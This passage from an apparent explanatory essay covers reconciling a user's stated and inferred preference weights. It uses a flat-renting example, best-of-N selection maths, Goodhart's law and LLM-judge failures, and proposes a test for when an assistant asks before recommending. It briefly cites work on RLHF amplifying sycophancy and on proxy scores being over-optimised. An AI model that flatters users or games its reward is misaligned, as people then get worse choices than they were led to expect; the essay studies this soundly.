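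McClelland's method of calculating losses can be extended to the renter. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the best available flats lie on a curved surface where the squares of the three scores add up to 1. A search using the stated weights ends at a flat scoring 0.69 on rent and 0.51 on both commute and space. One using the inferred weights ends at a flat scoring 0.95 on rent, 0.27 on commute and 0.14 on space. Under either set of weights, the flat found using the other set is worth 14 per cent less than the best one. If the best flats lay on a plane instead, so that a gain in one score always meant an equal loss in another, both searches would end at the cheapest flat.

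This is an argument from geometry, not an experimental finding. A second argument concerns AI systems that generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for how much this changes the average of any other property g:

change in g = N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

U is a response's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and Cov (the covariance) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When N is 100, Uᴺ⁻¹ is about 0.37 for a response at the 99th percentile but 0.00003 for one at the 90th, so the result depends almost entirely on responses at the very top. If g is the score under the renter's other set of weights, a high correlation across ordinary responses is little help in predicting what an intensive search will find.

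Searching more flats can improve the result under both sets of weights, even when they disagree. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.72, the best of 10 flats by one set of weights is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by that set and 1.1 by the other. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.2 and 2.3, so the gap roughly doubles. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls a case "benign" when a measure stops being correlated with the goal as a system optimises it, but the goal keeps improving.

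*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests whether AI judges whose scores correlate with quality also pick the best response. In one example, four responses have true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives all four the same top score. Picking among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74, although the judge's scores could still correlate well with quality across a dataset. The paper reports that a judge can look reasonable on average and still choose badly among responses. This supports the general warning, but the paper concerns judges that can't tell responses apart, not competing criteria weights.

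Yang and colleagues tested weights more directly. Their pairwise weights beat equal weights by less than 3 percentage points at picking the better response, but training with them raised three models' length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates by two to three times as much. The two tests use different scales, so we can't tell exactly how much training enlarged the difference, but a small difference in accuracy came with a sizable difference in training results.

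### Similar weights, different favourites

People can also disagree about the winner when their stated weights are similar. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987) asked 37 non-experts to weight the attributes of three energy options, rate each option on them and rank the options overall. The options were nuclear power, coal, and a combination of geothermal power and conservation.

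Groups with different first choices gave similar weights and fairly similar ratings on each attribute, though each group tended to rate its favourite more highly. A model based on these shared judgments most closely matched the overall views of people who favoured conservation and generally conflicted with those of people who favoured nuclear power.

The groups' stated weights therefore can't explain why they preferred different options. Stillwell and colleagues suspect that people gave weights that sounded socially desirable, or ignored how much the options differed on each attribute. If so, the groups' true weights may have differed. Or the list may have left out something that mattered to the supporters of nuclear power. An assistant that compared only the weights would have found little disagreement and recommended the wrong option to those supporters.

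### A test for when to ask

The assistant should therefore check whether the winner changes, and how much a wrong choice would cost. McClelland proposed calculating the loss for every plausible combination of true and estimated weights. An assistant could adapt this as follows:

1. Convert the stated and inferred weights to the same ranges, and remove dominated options.
2. Score the remaining options with both sets of weights, and with any others that fit the evidence about as well.
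3. If the same option wins every time, and the person hasn't already said that they prefer another, recommend it without asking.
4. If the winner changes, calculate how much the person would lose by taking each possible winner when a different set of weights is right.
5. If every possible winner risks a loss that matters more than the interruption, ask. Otherwise, recommend the option with the smallest possible loss and mention the alternative.

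*Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews the many methods decision analysts have for the second and third steps. The third step also catches cases like the energy study, where the weights agree with each other but not with the person's favourite option.

Suppose a third flat, C, scores 80 on rent, 70 on commute and 60 on space. It gets 71 points with the stated weights and 76 with the inferred ones, beating A and B both times. It would also win with any weighted average of the two sets, so the assistant doesn't need to know how much to trust each one. Unless some other plausible weights favour a different flat, the assistant can recommend C.

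If only A and B are available, B wins under the stated weights and A wins under the inferred weights. With rents from £1,000 to £1,400, B's lead of 8 points is worth £80 a month, and A's lead of 16 points is worth about £90. Choosing the wrong one in either case would cost the renter the equivalent of roughly £1,000 over a year, so the assistant should ask the renter, who can then revise the weights, the scores or the choice. When two vacuum cleaners differ in value by only about £3, the assistant should just pick one.

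A system that generates its own options needs a different check, because it has no fixed shortlist. It could generate a few hundred options, rank them by the stated weights, and calculate the average score under the inferred weights at each rank. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that such a curve determines how well best-of-N selection will do, so one batch is enough to estimate the result for any smaller number of options. The search can continue if the score under the inferred weights keeps rising up to the top rank, but if it starts to fall, the system should ask the person before searching further.

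*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests something similar for training. A system would start with a rough estimate of the true reward and refine it when the remaining uncertainty begins to matter. Stopping training at that point is safer if the estimate is wrong, but it can give up real improvements that the system might be able to keep by asking the user a question.
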